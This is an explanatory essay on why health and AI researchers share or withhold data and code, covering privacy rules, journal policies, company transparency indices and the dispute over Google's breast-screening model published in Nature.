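In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits what hospitals and insurers may disclose about identifiable patients. They can release records after removing 18 kinds of identifiers, including names and most dates, or after an expert has judged the risk of identification to be very small. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, does not apply to anonymous data. But *The PLOS ONE collection on machine learning in health and biomedicine* (Celi, Citi and colleagues, 2019) explains that the regulation leaves a lot of room for argument about when data count as anonymous. Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4% of an organisation's worldwide annual revenue. A hospital's lawyer who is unsure whether data are anonymous therefore has much more reason to refuse to share them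 than to agree.

Removing names is often not enough to make patient data anonymous. A woman's age, the week of her biopsy and a rare diagnosis may together identify her. Researchers can make these details less precise, but each change makes the data less useful. If they replace the dates of two mammograms with the year, for instance, nobody can study how fast a tumour grew between them.

Consent is a separate obstacle. Patients agree to a particular study, and if the consent form didn't mention sharing their data, the researchers may need new approval from an ethics committee. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* describes requests for data from 130 surgical trials. Eleven teams replied that they would not share, and five of them said they lacked ethics approval. Researchers can avoid this problem in new studies by asking patients for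 permission to share at the start.

Patients seem fairly willing to share their data. Celi and colleagues cite a survey of clinical trial participants in which 93% would let scientists use their data and 82% thought the benefits of sharing outweighed the drawbacks. Wu and colleagues, however, write that over 89% of patients oppose secondary use of their data. That figure probably comes from a survey in which only 11% of American adults were willing to share health data with technology companies, which is a different question from whether they oppose secondary use. People who volunteer for trials may also be more willing to share their data than patients whose records a hospital collected during treatment.

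How much of the shortage does privacy explain? Hamilton and colleagues found that medical researchers with human data were 56% less likely to actually share them than researchers whose data did not come from people. This allows a rough calculation. Suppose a fraction $h$ of medical articles use human data, and the other articles share data at a rate $r$. The human studies then share at a rate of $0.44r$, and the two groups together have to produce the overall 2%:

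$$0.44r \cdot h + r(1-h) = 0.02 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{0.02}{1 - 0.56h}$$

If half of all articles use human data, $r$ is 2.8%, and it stays below 4.6% even if nearly all of them do. If researchers shared human data as readily as other data, the overall rate would therefore rise from 2% to less than 5%. The estimate of 56% is uncertain, and at its most extreme plausible value the overall rate could be a little over 8%. By comparison, about seven in ten language-processing papers with new data offered a download. Privacy seems to roughly halve sharing where it applies, but medical researchers would share little even without privacy constraints.

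The reasons authors give for withholding data are hard to interpret. Celi and colleagues report that investigators typically name privacy as their main reason. But of 153 trial reports in three leading journals that said the data were not available, 15 cited privacy and 83 gave no reason. Some authors who gave no reason may have had privacy in mind and thought it too obvious to mention.

### Who owns the data, and who gets the credit

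Academics often do not own the data they analyse. A hospital or national registry holds the records and lets a team use them for one project, so the team is not free to release them. Among 545 health studies from 2022 whose authors did not intend to share data, 20% gave the reason that the authors were not the data's custodian, and 13% cited privacy. Hospitals may also see their records as a valuable asset, and many store them in systems that can't exchange data with each other.

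When researchers do control the data, they have often spent years collecting them. A trial team may recruit and follow patients for most of a decade, and it expects to publish several papers from the data, starting with the main result and perhaps continuing with analyses of side effects or of older patients. If it releases all the data with the first paper, other people can write the later ones. A machine learning team that publishes a new collection of images, by contrast, gains a citation whenever another group tests a model on them, and wide use makes the collection more valuable as a benchmark.

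This worry led to a public dispute in January 2016. Dan Longo and Jeffrey Drazen, two editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote an editorial that supported data sharing in principle but reported a fear among researchers who run trials that a new class of people, whom some called "research parasites", would take data that others had gathered. They might publish analyses that the original team had planned, or use the data to try to disprove its conclusions. Longo and Drazen recommended that outsiders bring a new idea to the original team, then collaborate and publish with them.

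Many scientists were angry, mainly because trying to disprove published findings is a normal part of science. Co-authorship also works much better for asking a new question than for checking the old answer, since a team has little reason to help someone prove it wrong. Within days, Drazen wrote that the journal was committed to data sharing. In 2017 a group of researchers began giving annual Research Parasite Awards for good work with other people's data.

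The complaint about credit is easier to defend. Later in 2016 an international group of trial researchers asked for two to five years of exclusive use of their data after publication, depending on how long the trial had taken. That would protect their later papers. But doctors may start to act on a trial as soon as it is published, and under this proposal nobody outside the team could check the results for years.

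Surveys suggest that these fears are common but that practical obstacles matter at least as much. In *Complementary, alternative, and integrative medicine researchers' practices and perceived barriers*, 37% of respondents worried about unintended uses of their data and 32% about misinterpretation, while 29% cited patient privacy and 26% did not know how to prepare data for sharing. In *The most prevalent perceived barriers to sharing research data*, health and life scientists at the University of Bristol ranked lack of time first and rated it as a bigger problem for their colleagues than for themselves. People with strong views on sharing are probably more likely to answer such surveys, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

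### Journals that ask for a statement instead of the data

Medical journals could make data sharing a condition of publication, and in January 2016 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, proposed doing so for clinical trials. Researchers would have had to share the anonymised data of individual patients within six months of publication. The editors argued that researchers owe this to participants, who have put themselves at risk. After much debate, the committee adopted a weaker rule in June 2017. Since July 2018, trial reports have had to include a statement on whether the data will be shared, but researchers may still decline to share it.

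Of 487 trials that appeared in those three journals in the first two years of the rule, 334 (69%) were published with a promise to share data. By April 2020, only one trial had anonymised patient data openly available on a journal's website. Another 89 had named a repository, but only 17 of those had deposited anything. Many of the others had a waiting period, so some data may have appeared later. In the surgical journals, the team asked for data directly and obtained them for 2 of 65 trials published before the rule and 2 of 65 published after it.

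Data-sharing statements are also unreliable as plans. Zhang, Bierer and colleagues (2025) found that most trials in public registers specify no plan to share data. In more than half of the published trials, the data-sharing statement in the paper differed from the one in the register.

Stricter journal rules seem to increase data sharing, but few journals have them. *Researcher Adherence to Journal Data Sharing Policies* (Tan, Lin and colleagues) covers 134 leading medical journals with a data policy. Of these, 36 required sharing and 98 only recommended it. Authors were more likely to plan to share where the journal required it, and they set fewer conditions. But most authors who planned to share kept the right to decide who could have the data and for what purpose.

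Hamilton and colleagues estimated that 33% of articles actually shared data where journals required it, 8% where journals encouraged it and 4% where journals had no policy. Each figure comes from only two or three studies, and the ranges are so wide (5 to 69% for required sharing) that only the order is informative. Where journals told authors to share on request, about 21% of requests succeeded.

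The best test so far of journal sharing policies comes from *The BMJ*. In 2013 it required drug and device trials to share data on reasonable request, and in 2015 it extended this to all trials. Sharing stayed "disappointingly low", the journal's editors wrote in *Mandatory data and code sharing for research published by The BMJ* (Loder, Macdonald and colleagues, 2024). From May 2024, they required researchers to put trial data in a public repository before publication and to submit the analysis code for every kind of research.

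*Availability of individual patient data* (2026) compares data sharing at six medical journals. None of the 32 trials that *The BMJ* published in 2023 had openly available patient data, but 19 of the 33 it published in 2025 did. At the other five journals, which have looser data-sharing rules, the share in 2025 ranged from 0 to 5.6%. Trial teams that object to sharing may now submit their papers elsewhere, so the increase would probably be smaller at other journals if they all adopted *The BMJ*'s rule. Even so, *The BMJ* published about as many trials in 2025 as in 2023. Seven of its 2025 papers linked to a repository where the checkers found no data, so journals with a strict rule still need to check the links.

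David Moher, who co-wrote Martin-Rodriguez, Fernandez-Gonzalo and Moher (2026), *The data transparency crisis in research*, told Times Higher Education that journals publish very little about how they monitor their own data-sharing rules. He wants them to stop accepting offers to share data on request, and to check access to the data before they accept a paper. This matters particularly to people who combine many trials to write treatment guidelines, because without the patients' data they have to work from published averages and fill the gaps with assumptions.

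### Genomics, where sharing is normal

Some health researchers share their data by default. Hamilton and colleagues estimated that 57% of articles with genetic sequence data actually shared them, compared with 1% of articles with trial data. The 57% estimate comes from three studies and could be anywhere from 12% to 96%. But *How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?* (2026) found a similar ranking in 6.8 million biomedical articles from 2011 to 2025. Genomics and structural biology were at the top, and clinical research and public health were at the bottom.

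Genomics had firm rules on data sharing early. In 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed to release new sequences within a day, before anyone had written a paper about them. Journals then made it routine for authors to deposit sequences in a public database and print the entry number in the article. A sequence is also of limited use until researchers can compare it with many others, so geneticists need each other's data much as machine learning researchers need common test sets.

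Data sharing in genomics does not prove that privacy is a weak excuse for withholding health data, because many sequences come from bacteria, viruses or animals, and researchers often have to apply for access to human genomes. Comparing medical and forensic geneticists is more informative. In work cited by Hamilton and colleagues, medical geneticists shared human mitochondrial and Y-chromosomal DNA data in 64% of cases, and forensic geneticists did so in 90%. A follow-up by the same team attributed the difference mostly to how much each discipline values openness, since both handled the same kind of human data.

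### Why the code stays private too

Almost none of the reasons for withholding data apply to code. A script that reads a table of patients and fits a model does not contain the patients' data. Celi and colleagues mention one exception, word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), because a model trained on detailed medical notes could carry traces of those notes. Researchers also have to check that they haven't typed a patient's number into the script, but this is much less work than anonymising a hospital's records. Hospitals' ownership of records doesn't cover a script that an academic wrote, and nobody can use the script to write the team's next paper without the data.

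Celi and colleagues conclude that researchers withhold code because "effort outweighs reward". Authors fear that readers will find bugs, think their code is too messy to show, or don't want to answer users' questions. *Exploratory Insights into Barriers and Open Practices for Computational Reproducibility* reports a survey across disciplines that 133 people completed. In it, 65% named the time needed to write documentation as a barrier to sharing code, and 51% named the pressure to publish. Several asked for training in basic programming. A doctor who learned statistics to analyse one trial has probably never used GitHub. But most medical researchers could share a script of their analysis, because their statistical software can save the steps as one.

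Health researchers also gain less from sharing than machine learning researchers, who reuse and cite each other's code. A doctor who runs a new trial of a blood pressure drug doesn't need to rerun the script from the last trial. Wu and colleagues found that in AI for health, papers with both public data and code received on average 110% more citations than papers with neither. They add that individual academics may not notice a difference, because the two groups' citation counts overlap so much and most papers get fewer than ten citations.

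Health papers may need the code more than most, however. Before researchers can train a model on hospital records, they have to decide which patients to include, what to do about missing blood tests and how to group thousands of diagnosis codes. Another team that makes these choices differently can get different results from the same data, and a methods section rarely has room to describe them all. Sharing code can also expose simple mistakes. *JAMA* retracted and replaced a 2018 trial report because of one faulty command. It was meant to change the control group's label from 1 to 0 and the treatment group's from 2 to 1, but it swapped the groups, which almost completely reversed the trial's results. A reader with the script and a description of the original labels could have spotted the error without seeing any patient records.

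Researchers can share their code even when the data must stay private. OpenSAFELY is a British platform on which researchers analyse electronic health records. The records stay private, but publishing the code is a standard part of the work. *OpenSAFELY* reports that all 59 papers completed on the platform and indexed by January 2024 shared their code. By contrast, Liu, Jorm and colleagues (2026), in *Extent of Open Science Practices in the Reporting of Real World Evidence*, checked 41 papers from a journal devoted to research with population data, a field where researchers often can't share the data. None linked to its code, although one included it as a supplement and two offered it on request.

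Authors also tend to comply when an editor asks them to share. For a collection of papers on machine learning in health, Celi and colleagues made sharing code a condition of publication and did not accept intellectual property as an excuse. They report that authors were generally receptive, and that several replaced "available upon request" with a link to a public dataset. These authors knew the conditions when they submitted, so they were probably more willing than average. The editors did not try to run the code. *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* have now adopted similar requirements, and *PLOS Medicine* requires authors to release all the code they wrote for their findings. Its *Code Sharing Guidance* encourages reviewers to look at the code but does not change how they assess a paper.

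### What health research demands instead

Health researchers have stricter rules than computer scientists about what to write down before a study begins. A trial team has to enter its plan in a public register before it recruits the first patient, including the main outcome it will measure, and it usually publishes a full protocol as well. This guards against an error that shared code would not reveal. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the team measures 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

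$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If the team reports only that outcome, its code and data will still reproduce the result. A reader can discover the problem only by comparing the paper with the original plan. Machine learning researchers face a similar temptation when they try many versions of a model and report the one with the best test score, but their conferences do not ask them to register a plan.

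*Monitoring of Open Science practices*, which includes a hand check of 312 articles, found that 99% of randomised trials in ten leading medical journals had been registered and 95% shared their protocol. The ICMJE has made registration a condition of publication since 2005, but it only asks for a statement about data. This stricter rule is not the only reason registration is more common than data sharing, because some countries also require registration by law, and registering a trial takes far less work than preparing a dataset. Still, the registration rate shows that the same editors can change what nearly every trial team does.

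Health research also has a tradition of reporting guidelines, such as CONSORT for randomised trials and TRIPOD+AI for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. These are checklists of what a paper must describe. TRIPOD+AI includes items on data and code, but authors can satisfy them by saying that neither is available.

Most of these safeguards apply to trials. Of the articles in the ten journals that were neither trials nor meta-analyses, 15% were registered and 19% shared a protocol. Nearly all machine learning studies in health fall into this group, because they use existing records. McDermott and colleagues found that the field had lacked such advance checks. They doubt that registration would suit it as it stands, since developing a model takes a lot of trial and error and many teams use the same dataset for different purposes. They suggest that the keepers of shared datasets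 could instead release new data regularly, or change which patients are in the official test set, so that researchers can't keep adjusting their models to the same few patients.

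## Do companies share less than universities?

Companies release code with their papers less often than universities do. The gap was 14 percentage points in a study of computer graphics and 19 in a study of language processing. Companies do no worse on data by the usual measure, but that measure counts whether a paper uses a public dataset, not whether the researchers released their own. These comparisons also cover only the work that companies choose to publish. Many AI companies publish almost nothing, and most companies behind the best-known models disclose little about how they trained them.

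### Code in published papers

Bonneel, Coeurjolly and colleagues (2020), in *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics*, looked for the software behind all 374 papers from the 2014, 2016 and 2018 editions of SIGGRAPH, the leading computer graphics conference. They found it for 42 of the 134 papers with at least one company author (31.3%) and 109 of the 240 purely academic papers (45.4%). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.031, corrected for the number of tests the team ran), but the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 24 percentage points.

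The count is generous because it includes 18 papers that came with a program readers could run but no source code to show how it worked. Subject matter may explain part of the gap. Software was available for 57.9% of papers on images but only 26.9% of those on animation and simulation, a subject of obvious interest to film studios. If companies did more work on animation, they would look more secretive than they are. Bonneel and colleagues did not adjust for this, and suggest that employers' rules explain the gap.

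The gap also appears in language processing, where sharing is much more common. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) sampled 100 papers at random from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference in the field. Of the 50 academic papers, 47 (94%) linked to public code or data, compared with 33 of the 44 papers with a company author (75%) and five of the six from non-profit organisations. Fisher's exact test on the academic and company counts gives a p-value of about 0.02. The true gap could again be much smaller or larger than the observed 19 points, from about 5 to 33.

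EMNLP had told its reviewers to consider whether a submission met its reproducibility criteria, which included releasing code. They still accepted 15 papers without code, 11 of which had a company author. Aitken and colleagues think the conference's separate industry track would have suited such papers better.

Both studies count a paper as a company paper if a single author works for a company. A doctoral student's paper with one co-author at Google therefore falls into the company group, even if the student wrote all the code and the university had no objection to releasing it. This probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose half of the 44 company papers at EMNLP were of this kind and had code as often as academic papers. The rate $x$ for the other half would then follow from

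$$0.5 \times 0.94 + 0.5x = 0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.56$$

The real effect may be weaker. When Aitken and colleagues instead classified each paper by the affiliation of most of its authors, their main results changed only slightly.

Wu and colleagues' study of AI-for-health papers avoids this problem by treating mixed teams as a separate group. Papers whose authors all worked for companies shared code slightly less often than academic or mixed papers. Most papers in every group shared no code, which left little room for a large gap. The difference is also too small to rely on, given the errors in the study's keyword search.

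Academic researchers in natural language processing depend heavily on what companies release, even though companies are less likely to release the code behind a given paper. In the EMNLP sample, 16 company papers introduced a new dataset and five introduced a new pre-trained model, which others can adapt to their own tasks. The academic papers introduced ten datasets and two such models. Of the 100 papers, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, and companies had produced nearly all of these models.

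### Public data in published papers

In AI for health, papers written entirely by company staff mentioned public datasets more often than other papers did. This surprised Wu and colleagues, who think it may be because they counted research hospitals as academic institutions. A hospital team can train a mammogram model on its own patients' images, which it usually can't release, while a start-up without patients has to download a public collection. The start-up's paper then counts as using public data, although the company has released nothing.

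Coakley and colleagues found a similar split between code and data in AI research generally. They compared how often company and academic conference papers documented each of seven items, such as code, datasets and hardware, at each conference in each year from 2014 to 2024. Company papers were ahead in 200 of the 378 comparisons, academic papers were ahead in 177, and one was a tie. If the two groups were equal, companies would do at least this well about 13% of the time, so the overall result shows no clear difference.

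Academic papers were ahead in most comparisons up to 2017, but company papers have been ahead since 2018, in about 140 of 245. Results for single items show that this lead comes largely from better descriptions and from using public data, rather than from sharing more. Across the 35 combinations of conference and year from 2018 to 2024, academic papers led on open code in about 30. Company papers led on open datasets in about 30, and on describing how they had split the data in nearly all. Company papers did better at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, while academic papers were still ahead in most comparisons at AAAI and IJCAI.

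These comparisons show which group was ahead but not by how much, so a lead of half a percentage point counts the same as one of 20 points. Coakley and colleagues give percentages by affiliation only for three early conferences, AAAI in 2014 and 2016 and IJCAI in 2016. At those conferences, 10.9% of academic papers had open code, compared with 9.9% of company papers, and 67.9% of academic papers used open datasets, compared with 63.3% of company papers. The academic lead on code may have grown or shrunk since. The comparisons are also not independent, because each paper enters seven of them and the same laboratories publish every year. Coakley and colleagues also count a paper with one company author as a company paper, as in the graphics and language studies.

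### When fewer papers make a company look more open

Coakley and colleagues suggest that the better documentation in company papers has to do with which papers companies still publish. The share of papers with a company author has fallen since it peaked between 2018 and 2021. Those that remain may be essentially academic research, done by people who trained at universities and kept to the same standards. Companies may also publish mainly when the material no longer gives them an advantage, or when openness helps their reputation. In that case, they would have stopped publishing the work they used to guard rather than become more open about it.

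The timing fits this explanation poorly. Company papers took the lead in 2018, when the company share was at or near its peak. The fall in that share therefore cannot have started the improvement, though it may have helped sustain it.

Coakley and colleagues also write that the number of company papers has declined, but their evidence is a falling percentage. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the company share would have had to drop by more than 45% for the number of company papers to fall. The percentage may have fallen because universities increased their output faster. At EMNLP, which is not one of the five, the share of sampled papers with a company author rose from 24% in 2019–2021 to 44% in 2022.

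So it is uncertain how much selection has affected these figures, but the effect can be large. Suppose a company completes 100 research projects a year, 60 of them close to its products. At first it publishes a paper on every project, and releases the code for 10 of those 60 and for 32 of the other 40. Later it stops publishing the projects close to its products and treats the others as before.

| | Papers | Papers with code | Share of papers with code | Share of projects with code |
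|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 42 | 42% | 42% |
| After | 40 | 32 | 80% | 32% |

Anyone who counts papers will see code sharing almost double. Yet the company has not become more open about a single project, and outsiders have lost 60 papers a year, ten of them with code. In general,

$$\frac{\text{papers with code}}{\text{projects}} = \frac{\text{papers}}{\text{projects}} \times \frac{\text{papers with code}}{\text{papers}}$$

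In the example, the first fraction on the right falls from 1 to 0.4 and the second rises from 0.42 to 0.8. Studies of conference papers measure only the second fraction. Universities leave projects unpublished too, but their researchers need papers to get jobs and grants, so the first fraction is probably higher at universities and less likely to fall when a result is valuable.

### Companies that publish almost nothing

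Outsiders can check whether a company publishes at all, even though they can't count its unannounced projects. In July 2026, John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and his colleagues posted a preprint called *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. (A unicorn is a private company worth more than a billion dollars.) Ioannidis had done similar work on biotechnology, and in 2015 he was the first to publicly question why the blood-testing company Theranos had so little peer-reviewed research. Theranos's data later turned out to be fraudulent.

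*超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that researchers identified 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025. They searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints in which someone from the company had a leading role, such as first author. They found 2,077, of which 1,389 were peer reviewed. More than half of the companies had none. In 2025, the unicorns accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers.

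The top 5% of companies, about 16 of them, received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the criteria.

The preprint does not cover blog posts or technical reports, in which many AI companies now announce their models and sometimes release code or data. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, told reporters that it hardly matters whether a result appears in a journal or on a blog, as long as the company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the result and build on it. The preprint's count could miss a company that does this and include one that publishes many papers but releases nothing with them.

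The sample also excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta, which run some of the largest research laboratories in the field, because they are listed on the stock market and so are not unicorns. Some of the 317 companies probably sell services that rely on other companies' models, such as invoice sorting, and have little research to report. A lack of papers from these companies would not mean that they are withholding discoveries.

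Ioannidis's complaint applies more to companies that make scientific claims. He finds it contradictory that an industry which says it is reshaping science leaves so little scientific record, and asks how else anyone can tell whether its claims are true and reproducible. If a start-up says its model discovers drugs but has published nothing, that is a fair reason to doubt it. For the 317 companies as a group, the count shows that papers are a poor guide to what AI companies do, but it doesn't measure how much research they keep secret.

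### What companies disclose about their main models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as the ones behind chatbots. The index counts information a company has made public anywhere, including in technical reports. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators on which it disclosed enough. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and energy. The others cover the model itself, including how the company tested it, and what happens after release, such as the rules for users.

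The index does not score universities, and it would have few to score, since industry's share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to figures that Aitken and colleagues cite. It also measures disclosure in general rather than reproducibility, so a clear usage policy earns points just as a description of the training data does.

The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, the highest score since the index began in 2023, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and the effects of that use. Most reported many tests of their models, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, an overlap that can inflate a model's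 test scores.

Companies that release a model's weights do not always explain how they made the model. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both have open flagship models, averaged 81 points. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30, below the average for all 13 companies. The type of customer seems to matter more, since the top three companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

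The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but Wan and colleagues revised them for 2025, so the fall from 58 to 40 does not mean that companies withdrew nearly a third of what they had disclosed. The revised indicators require, for example, the five main sources of each kind of training data, such as public, licensed and synthetic data. A company that describes its sources in general terms might have earned a point under the old indicators and none under the new ones, without having changed what it discloses.

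The list of companies also changed. xAI entered the index for the first time with one of the two lowest scores. This explains only part of the fall, because the average would still be just 46 without xAI and Midjourney.

The way the team collected information probably affected the scores too. In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report on its own practices. In 2025 six did not, so the team searched for the information itself, with some help from AI agents. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, perhaps because they care more about transparency, but also because an outside search can miss things. Mistral, which lost 37 points, was one of the six. The 2024 reports had also contributed a lot to the rise in the average from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. In them, companies made new information public for 16.6 indicators on average.

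Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a loss of information however the indicators are worded. The drops also varied widely, from 2 points for Amazon, 5 for Anthropic and 6 for Google to 14 for OpenAI and 29 for Meta. IBM scored ten points more than the best company of 2024, so the new indicators did not rule out a high score.

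Rankings within a single edition are more reliable than changes in the average, because all the companies are scored on the same indicators. Six companies have been in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Among these six, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

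## What happened when leading journals published company AI results without code?

*Nature* published papers on a breast-screening model from Google in January 2020 and on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of proteins and other molecules, in May 2024. Neither paper came with code, and both times other scientists protested publicly. Google then supplied some missing training settings for the breast-screening model, and DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's inference code and offered the weights to academics, but neither company released its training code in response.

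### How a journal's code policy works

*Nature* expects authors to share their data, materials and code with readers as a condition of publication. They have to tell the editors about any restrictions when they submit a paper. Referees can ask to see code that is central to the paper's claims. The published article includes a code availability statement, in which the authors say where readers can get the code or that it isn't available to them. Editors may reject a paper if important code is missing, but they don't have to.

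The policy is therefore a default that editors can waive. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor in chief, said in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* that the journal accepts that some data and code will not be open. The editors consider "many different factors", including biosecurity and ethics, and work with the authors on a substitute such as pseudocode. They don't have to publish their reasons. The mammography paper included its authors' reason for withholding the code. The statement in the AlphaFold 3 paper included a web server address, some restrictions and the location of the pseudocode, but no explanation of why the code was missing.

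Journals made exceptions for companies before modern AI. In 2001 *Science* published a human genome sequence from Celera, a private company, and let it keep the data on its own website, with limits on downloads and commercial use. Other geneticists had to put their sequences in a public database. Celera did the same with its data in 2005.

### Google's breast-screening paper

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020) came from Scott Mayer McKinney and colleagues at Google, DeepMind and several hospitals and universities. They tested their model on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the United States, and compared its decisions with radiologists' original decisions. On the American mammograms, the model's false alarm rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists', and the share of cancers it missed was 9.4 points lower. In the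 UK, where two people read every mammogram, its false alarm rate was 1.2 points lower than the first reader's, and the share of cancers it missed was 2.7 points lower. It also did better than six radiologists who read 500 of the American cases for the study.

The model combined three neural networks: one analyzed suspicious spots (lesions), one analyzed each breast, and one analyzed the whole case. The team did not release the training code because it had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They said their written description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the model with public software.

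That October Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, disputed this in *Nature*. Their co-authors included Joelle Pineau, who had led the NeurIPS reproducibility programme the year before, and John Ioannidis. They went through the paper's description and recorded which hyperparameters it gave for each network:

| Network | What the paper gave | What it left out or left unclear |
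|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Optimizer (gradient descent with momentum) and batch size (4) | Learning rate, its schedule, the amount of momentum, and length of training |
| Breast | Learning rate (0.0001), its schedule, optimizer (one called Adam), and length of training (120,000 "epochs") | Batch size (unclear) |
| Case | Batch size (2) | Learning rate, its schedule, optimizer, and length of training |

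The optimizer is the rule that turns the measured error into changes in the weights, and momentum is how much of the previous change carries over into the next. Of the 16 settings that the critics considered relevant, the paper gave seven, left out eight and was unclear about one. Anyone rebuilding the case network would have had to guess its learning rate, schedule, optimizer and length of training. Four options for each would make $4^4 = 256$ combinations, although an experienced team would not need to try them all. The paper also left out the settings for data augmentation, which randomly changes training images, for example by rotating them, to help a model cope with variation.

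The critics also made small mistakes. They treated momentum as irrelevant to the case network, but nobody can know that without knowing the optimizer. The 120,000 "epochs" are almost certainly training steps, because an epoch is a full pass through the data and no team would go through thousands of mammograms that many times.

Besides the missing numbers, Haibe-Kains and colleagues asked for the model's weights and the training code, even if the code would not run outside Google. They also wanted a small public or artificial dataset to show how the code processes images. If Google could not share the patients' images, they wanted it to release the model's prediction and the correct label for each case, and to let some independent investigators see the images and verify the analysis. With the predictions and labels, readers could recompute the error rates and see how they change if the model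 flags more or fewer women, but could not tell whether the labels were right.

They argued that the standard should be higher for medical research because lives may depend on it, and warned that results nobody can check may lead to harmful clinical trials. This happened at Duke University, where researchers enrolled cancer patients in trials that relied on a method for predicting which drug would work from gene activity. Two outside statisticians had to reconstruct the analysis from partial data and found basic errors such as mislabelled samples.

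The critics were probably too optimistic about data sharing in medicine. They wrote that the proportion of biomedical papers with shared raw data had risen to 20%, far above what Hamilton and colleagues later estimated.

### Which of Google's reasons covered the training code?

McKinney and six colleagues from Google answered in the same issue, in *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They thanked the critics for noticing the missing hyperparameters and supplied them in an addendum to the paper, along with more detail on data augmentation. They declined to release the code and the model, for several reasons that apply to different artifacts:

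| Google's reason | Images | Weights | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google does not own the American images | Yes | No | No |
| Wide release of images would put patients' privacy at risk | Yes | No | No |
| The model may count as a medical device, and liability is unsettled | No | Yes | No |
| Weights can reveal facts about the training data | No | Yes | No |
| Developing medical technology has to be financially sustainable | No | Yes | Possibly |
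| Most of the code is already public, and the rest is of little use to others | No | No | Yes |

Google had good reason not to publish the images. The American hospital's ethics board had approved sharing its images with one trusted partner, not with the public. The British images, the larger of the two collections, came from OPTIMAM, a database Google had helped to fund. Any researcher can apply for access to it, and another group had already published results from it. The critics had suggested much the same kind of controlled access for data that cannot be public.

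The case for withholding the weights was weaker but reasonable. Someone could run an unapproved model on real patients, and an attacker might work out facts about the women whose images were used to train it. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had suggested differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single patient has much influence on the weights. But that generally means retraining the model, and the new model would not be the one whose results *Nature* had published. Still, a team at New York University had put the weights of its own mammography model online in 2019 despite such risks.

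Only the last reason in the table directly concerns the training code. McKinney and colleagues said they had built most of the model from programs that Google had already made public, such as standard image-recognition networks. They considered much of the remaining code, which moved data around and coordinated Google's computers, "of scant scientific value". That may well be true of most of the lines, but the public programs are general tools, and a reader also needs to know how the team connected and trained them. The addendum added details missing from the written description, but readers could not check whether the description now matched the program. Even code that runs only at Google would have shown the learning rate for each network, which the critics had to ask for.

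The financial reason could also apply to the training code, because a competitor might learn from it, but McKinney and colleagues gave that reason only when they discussed the finished model. They did not directly answer the request for predictions and labels, though they said they were cautious about sharing anything derived from patient data.

### What became of the breast-screening model

Google licensed the model commercially in November 2022 to iCAD, which makes mammography software. About nine months later, MedTech Dive reported that the companies had extended the licence from five years to 20 and that iCAD's product might serve as a second reader if regulators approved. DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the imaging company RadNet, bought iCAD in July 2025 (Imaging Technology News, 2025).

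Researchers have also tested the model in hospitals. *Triaging mammography with artificial intelligence* (Friedewald, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study of 1,000 women who came for screening between March 2021 and May 2022. In one group, a simplified version of the model, without the breast network, flagged women who might have cancer so that they could get further tests sooner.

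The largest test came in March 2026. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an updated version of the model on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including many that no radiologist had seen on the original images. By that strict standard, the model caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It cleared 94.3% of healthy women, slightly fewer than the reader's 95.2%.

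The model then did less well on new patients. In 2023, the team connected it to two London services without letting it influence anyone's care. They had used mammograms from around 2016 to set the threshold, the score above which the model flags a woman for more tests. At that threshold, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team raised the threshold after about two weeks, aiming for the model to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. It then flagged 6.7% at the first service, which met the target, but still flagged 10% at the second, compared with 4.7% for the reader.

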